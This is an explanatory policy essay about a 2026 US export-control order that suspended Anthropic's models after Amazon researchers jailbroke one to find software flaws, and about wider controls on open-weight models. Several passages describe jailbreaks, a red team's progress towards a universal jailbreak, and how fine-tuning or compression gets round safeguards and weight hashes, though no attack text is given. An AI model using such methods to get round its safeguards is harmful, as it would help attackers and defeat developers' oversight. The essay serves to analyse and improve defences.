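On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, who used it to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was available to everyone.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the US Department of Commerce. The order barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Commerce relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence, as HEAL Security explains. Anthropic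 had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. The two sides disagree about what happened next, and both accounts come from unnamed people with a reason to blame the other side. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says that the company didn't take requests to fix the problem seriously and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic replied that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that officials gave no details in the first call and just asked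 the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic objected publicly the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and that recalling models over findings like this one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

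Myle reports in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* that the White House wanted Anthropic to test its own models, fix the jailbreaks it found and report them to the government. These three requests are reasonable as he describes them, but Myle treats them as a demand for a model with no jailbreaks, which nobody could meet. The difficulty was that nobody had defined how good the result had to be before the model could return.

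On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, about 100 according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it came back first because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

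Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes slightly more than the company's first statement. On 12 June, Anthropic had described a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

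If so, the shutdown kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it covers only what Amazon's researchers had asked for. On harder tasks, the same method might have got more out of Fable 5 than out of a small model. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Neither Amazon nor the government published evidence of this, so outsiders can't check the claim. By Anthropic's account, the government's testers later agreed that Fable 5's old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with a jailbreak that gave full access to those abilities.

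A different jailbreak may have been more worrying. The head of the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote on 9 June that his group had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the team got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

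The harms of the shutdown are clearer than its benefits. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The organisations that lost Mythos 5, including the US National Security Agency, were using it for defence. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems". That is too strong, since the order also stopped anyone who was misusing Fable 5, but there is no public evidence that anyone was using Amazon's method to do so.

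### What a provider can do that a forum cannot

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the method Amazon described. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Anthropic hasn't published how many more. Anthropic was already blocking many requests it thought were probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the filter would still not reach anything dangerous.

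Anthropic made Amazon's method mostly useless in under three weeks without deleting any posts, and Reddit could not have stopped the method from working by deleting every post about it.

The company has also proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and it is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has four criteria, and a forum can affect only the last two.

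| Criterion | What earns a high score | What a forum can do | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets far more than existing tools offer | Nothing | Block the ability, or offer it only to vetted users |
| Breadth | One method works for many kinds of attack | Nothing | Filter more kinds of request |
| Ease of weaponisation | The method works on the first or second try | Remove tips that save users effort | Make the method fail more often |
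| Discoverability | The method is widely known online | Remove posts that describe it | Ask researchers to report it privately first |

Discoverability still matters, partly because of how providers catch people. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Suppose that its monitoring has a chance m of noticing any one attempt at a jailbreak, and that someone makes k attempts. Then:

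chance of escaping notice = (1 − m)ᵏ

If a provider's monitoring detected 2% of jailbreak attempts (an invented figure), someone who needed 200 tries to find a working jailbreak would have less than a 2% chance of going unnoticed, while someone who copied one from a forum would need only one try and have a 98% chance. A careful attacker would spread the attempts over many accounts to lower the risk. Still, sharing removes the long search during which the provider would have had the best chance of noticing the attacker and closing the account. A forum ban that forced people to find their own jailbreaks would therefore help the provider's monitoring, even though it would not fix the model's vulnerabilities.

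Monitoring also has drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that customers disliked having their data kept, and a company with confidential code may prefer a provider that doesn't keep its data. Closing accounts is also a weak measure if banned users can easily open new ones.

The greatest of these powers is being able to switch a model off for everyone. Meta could not have done this to LLaMA after the leak. Anthropic could do it to Fable 5, but it could not switch the model off for foreign nationals alone, so all users lost access because of an order about foreign nationals.

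### Who may order a shutdown

Nobody disputed that Anthropic could patch its own model, but members of Congress from both parties questioned how the government had used its power over the company. On 18 June, lawmakers wrote to Lutnick that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under-secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review had been needed.

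S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He insisted that the order was based on the government's own risk assessment, not a phone call. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement.

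Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can volunteer to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. At the hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't. That may well persuade companies to show their models, but it gives them less reason to publicise a jailbreak they find themselves. It also gives a competitor a reason to report a jailbreak of a rival's model to officials before telling the rival.

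Anthropic later promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It also opened a programme for jailbreak reports on HackerOne, which many companies use to run bounties, and set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The severity scale may prove the most useful of these steps. If Commerce and Anthropic had agreed in advance on how to score a jailbreak, they could have debated the merits of Amazon's report instead of whether calls had been returned.

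Two House members introduced a bill on 23 July that would replace improvised orders with a statutory power. According to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a model if, for example, it had caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or if it threatened national security. Amazon's jailbreak caused no reported deaths or damage, so an order like the one in June would have to rely on the national security ground, which is the vaguest.

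## Controls that do not depend on removing copies

The US government could take Fable 5 away from its users because Anthropic ran the model, but no order to a developer can recall downloaded weights. Other proposals would help hubs recognise a model after someone has changed it, screen the people who download it, or act before anyone publishes it. Controls that apply earlier can generally achieve more, but they also draw more objections.

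### Recognising a changed model

The shared hashes that Wang, Xu and Lin recommend would cheaply catch unaltered re-uploads but miss most other versions of a banned model.

Suppose a tiny model has four weights: 0.82, −0.41, 0.13 and −0.67. Someone compresses it by rounding each weight to the nearest quarter, which gives 0.75, −0.5, 0.25 and −0.75. Every number changes, so the hashes won't match. Real compression also rounds the weights, usually without changing the model's behaviour much. Merging two models averages their weights, and further training shifts many of them slightly, so both also change the hash.

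A fingerprint compares the weights themselves. A simple one gives two models a score:

similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights in the same position in each model. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The tiny model and its compressed copy score 0.99. With only four weights, a score that high could be a coincidence, but two unrelated lists of a billion random numbers would almost never score above 0.0002.

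Testing whether one model derives from another takes more than a direct comparison of their weights, because someone can rearrange a model's weights without changing what it does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that have reconstructed a family tree of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models have independent origins. Developers can also add watermarks. Some depend on the software that generates the output, so users can switch them off. Others are part of the weights and last longer, but watermarks that are harder to remove tend to be easier to notice.

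A hub already has the files, so comparing them should cost much less than running every model. The difficulty is deciding what a match means. A version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed is closely related to the official GLM-5.3, and so are many harmless derivatives. A fingerprint can show that they belong to the same family, but it doesn't show which of them is dangerous. The hub could look more closely by calculating:

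change = uploaded weights − official weights

If the weight changes in an upload closely resembled those in a banned version, the upload would probably be a copy of it. But compression adds a rounding error to nearly every weight, and those errors may be larger than the change that removed the refusals.

Fingerprints would probably work better on adapters that imitate one person, because a hub that bans such an adapter has little reason to keep a close relative. For language models, a hub could use fingerprints to find relatives of a banned model and then test only those, perhaps a few hundred models instead of three million. It would still miss a model that someone trained from scratch on a banned model's answers, because the two would share no weights.

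### Gates, licences and model cards

A gated download requires visitors to identify themselves, accept conditions or wait for approval before they can get the weights. This makes the first recipients easier to trace and may discourage them from passing the file on. But anyone who gets the file from them bypasses the gate, as happened when Meta's LLaMA weights leaked. Gates also make access harder for honest users, particularly independent researchers.

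Developers also use licences and acceptable-use policies to try to control what people do with a model after downloading it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. About three-quarters had some safety information, but this was often just a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it. The more popular models were no better documented than the rest.

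Even a clear usage policy may not bind anyone. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making users agree to them. The policy may also conflict with the model's licence. Permissive open-source licences, which covered 61.4% of the models sampled, give people broad rights to use and share a model for any purpose. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample and mostly have such licences. Alibaba has also published a policy restricting their use, but the model cards and licences don't mention it.

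Chae and colleagues want developers to adopt standard safety cards that disclose a model's ancestry and test results, along with licences that include the usage rules. Both would take little work to adopt, and a hub could require them at upload. Many open-source developers would object to the licences, because the accepted definition of open source rules out licences that restrict what software can be used for. Chae and colleagues also acknowledge that developers usually can't see who is breaking the rules.

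Licences and model cards mostly bind people who are willing to follow them, but that includes most companies with customers and lawyers. A licence that forbids digitally undressing people in photographs could deter an established app company, though an anonymous one would ignore it. Model cards also help honest developers avoid accidentally building on a model whose safeguards have been removed, which is a real risk because so many developers install whatever is convenient.

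### Testing and staged release

A developer has the most control before publishing the weights. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, but it can't recall copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Useful testing has to cover modifications other people might make to the model. A model that refuses every dangerous request in its published form may answer them after a little further training. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, as far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported training it for harmful uses before release to see what would happen. Nobody can try every possible modification, and because there is no standard test, developers who choose their own can choose easy ones.

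Staged release lets a small group use the model first, or lets the public use it on the developer's servers, so that the developer can watch for misuse before publishing the weights. How much this helps depends on what the developer does with that time. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but simple techniques still usually defeated the model's safeguards.

A developer could also publish most of the weights and keep the rest on its own servers. Users would then need a connection to the developer for each step of an answer, which would be slow. If the withheld part is small, attackers may be able to reconstruct it. Another method would encrypt the weights so that people could use the model only with the developer's help. Current versions work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than even LLaMA.

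### Safeguards that resist removal

To make published models hard to turn to harmful uses, researchers have tried many ways of training them to resist tampering, but other researchers have usually defeated these methods quickly. Those who build the defences often report that they withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. In attacks by outside teams, the best have lasted only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

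Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems more promising. A model trained this way has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover, so the attacker would have to teach it the subject. Several studies found that filtering greatly reduces what models know about biological weapons, and some filtered models resisted thousands of steps of further training. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

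The evidence for filtering is mixed. It did little when researchers tried it on gpt-oss. It seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Filtering is least proven for hacking, the ability that worries people most about GLM-5.3. Hacking may be especially difficult to filter out because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

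Further training can undo even successful filtering of a model's training data. Thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although an attacker would also need suitable examples. When researchers gave a filtered model a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer, it could also answer questions about biological threats that it had never learned about. An expert would still be better at finding the right paper, and a model that already knew the subject might be too, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

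Anthropic has been working with AE Studio on modular training and considers it promising. The aim is presumably to let a developer leave a model's dangerous abilities out of the published version. For now, the only reliable way to keep a dangerous ability from spreading is to not publish a model that has it and to keep anyone from stealing that model. But withholding weights also has a drawback for safety, because it limits which models independent researchers can study. The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let them study a model close to the best available at the time.

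### The SAFE AI Act and other US bills

Members of Congress have proposed letting the government judge which models are safe to release. The most ambitious bill is the SAFE AI Act, which Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published as a discussion draft in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two others. None of the three has become law, but all would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

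Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but outside organisations would do the testing. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on outside organisations and would set no binding federal safety standards. An earlier Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

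Hashim and colleagues mention no special rules for open weights in the SAFE AI Act. Its power to block a release would work equally well for open and closed models, because the developer still controls both before release. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary order an emergency halt. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. An order could end access to a hosted model within hours, but for an open-weight model it could at most stop American companies from distributing or running more copies.

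The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability could be a much heavier burden for open-weight developers, because they can't limit the harm by withdrawing the model. If a model caused $2 million of damage a month, a company that hosted it and shut it down after a month might owe $2 million. If the company had published the weights and people kept using them for two years, it might owe $48 million.

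Courts would first have to decide whose model had caused the harm. If a distant derivative of an IBM model broke into a stranger's computer, the person running it, the last person to modify it, and IBM could all share the blame. Courts would also need to know whose intentions count. A criminal who tells a model stripped of its safeguards to rob a bank intends the robbery, but the original developer does not. Depending on how the final text deals with this, the rule might cover most misuse of open models or only models that go wrong by themselves.

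Another bill, the CLAIM Act, would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Liability spares the government from having to predict which models will be harmful. But a victim can't easily sue an anonymous uploader or a company abroad. Universities and small developers may also decide that releasing a harmless model is too risky, while a large company could insure itself.

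Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If open models continue to trail closed ones in hacking ability by only a few months, anyone could download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed ones long before then.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports followed that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and other companies published Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the government not to restrict open weights prematurely. More than 250 organisations eventually signed it.

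The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. It argues that open weights increase competition, let customers keep control of their own data, and help people develop safeguards. The companies had commercial reasons to sign, such as Nvidia's chip sales. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, signed within days. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported earlier that week that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open models.

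Anthropic did not sign. In a statement it published, Amodei denied ever supporting a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He pointed out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He proposed stricter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

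Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He called it hypocritical for AI companies to complain about distillation when they had trained their own models on other people's work, and noted that Anthropic had paid a large settlement over pirated books. He argued that distillation is a form of learning, not theft, and warned that restrictions would lead the world's developers to build on Chinese models.

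Masnick's criticism is more persuasive about distillation than about testing. Distillation helps smaller companies catch up, so Anthropic would gain commercially from a crackdown even if its security concerns were sincere. A test that applies equally to open and closed models is much less obviously self-serving, provided that the pass mark is public and small developers are exempt, as Amodei suggests. Without a published standard, an official could use the test to block any model, and Anthropic complained about that kind of discretion when it lost Fable 5.

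Amodei's case for testing became harder to accept in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that open-source developers also object that many safety proposals assume one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. In California, developers pointed out where this assumption didn't fit open-source work, and lawmakers changed their bills. This is probably a better route to acceptance than a private letter from an official, but it requires developers who understand legislation and have time to take part.

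dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the website software Drupal, proposes a compromise. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, hosts for showing where a file came from and whether anyone had altered it, and companies that build products for what the model can access. A government could block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. This would be a fair way to limit the government's power, although clear evidence may be hard to get before anyone has used the model.

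### When another country publishes the weights

The essay's second condition is difficult to meet when developers in several countries can build similar models. Suppose that n developers are each able to publish a model with some dangerous ability, and each has a chance q of doing so in any given month. Then:

chance that nobody has published one after t months = (1 − q)ⁿᵗ

The table uses an invented monthly chance of 5% for each developer and assumes that they decide independently.

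| Developers free to publish | Nobody has published after 6 months | Nobody has published after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 74% | 29% |

If three of the six developers were American, a US law that stopped them from publishing would make a six-month delay much more likely but would probably not prevent publication within two years. The real effect might be smaller, because developers in other countries could publish sooner to win customers American companies had given up. The day after Fable 5 went offline in June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and cited the shutdown as evidence that nobody could rely on American models, according to The Next Web.

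A delay of a few months would help much more against software attacks than against biological weapons. Software companies can fix many flaws in six months. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

Governments can also restrict who uses a foreign model. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples include Airbnb and DoorDash, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule would be fairly easy to enforce against contractors and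 could protect the government from hidden flaws in the models, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading one.

The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models. That would give companies an alternative to Chinese ones, but any American model good enough to compete would be equally available to criminals and foreign armies. The government would then have to decide which abilities an American open model may have, as it would under the SAFE AI Act.

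The first US rule to place export controls on model weights, in January 2025, left a gap by exempting any weights that a developer had already published. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. Amodei emphasises chips. He argues that Chinese companies can't build more powerful models than American companies without American chips, though he also complains of rampant smuggling. Chip controls could slow the training of the next dangerous model abroad but would do nothing about existing ones.

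Amodei concedes that mandatory testing would be effective only if it were global, which would require China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would also be at risk from them. An agreement on hacking seems much less likely, since governments hack each other.
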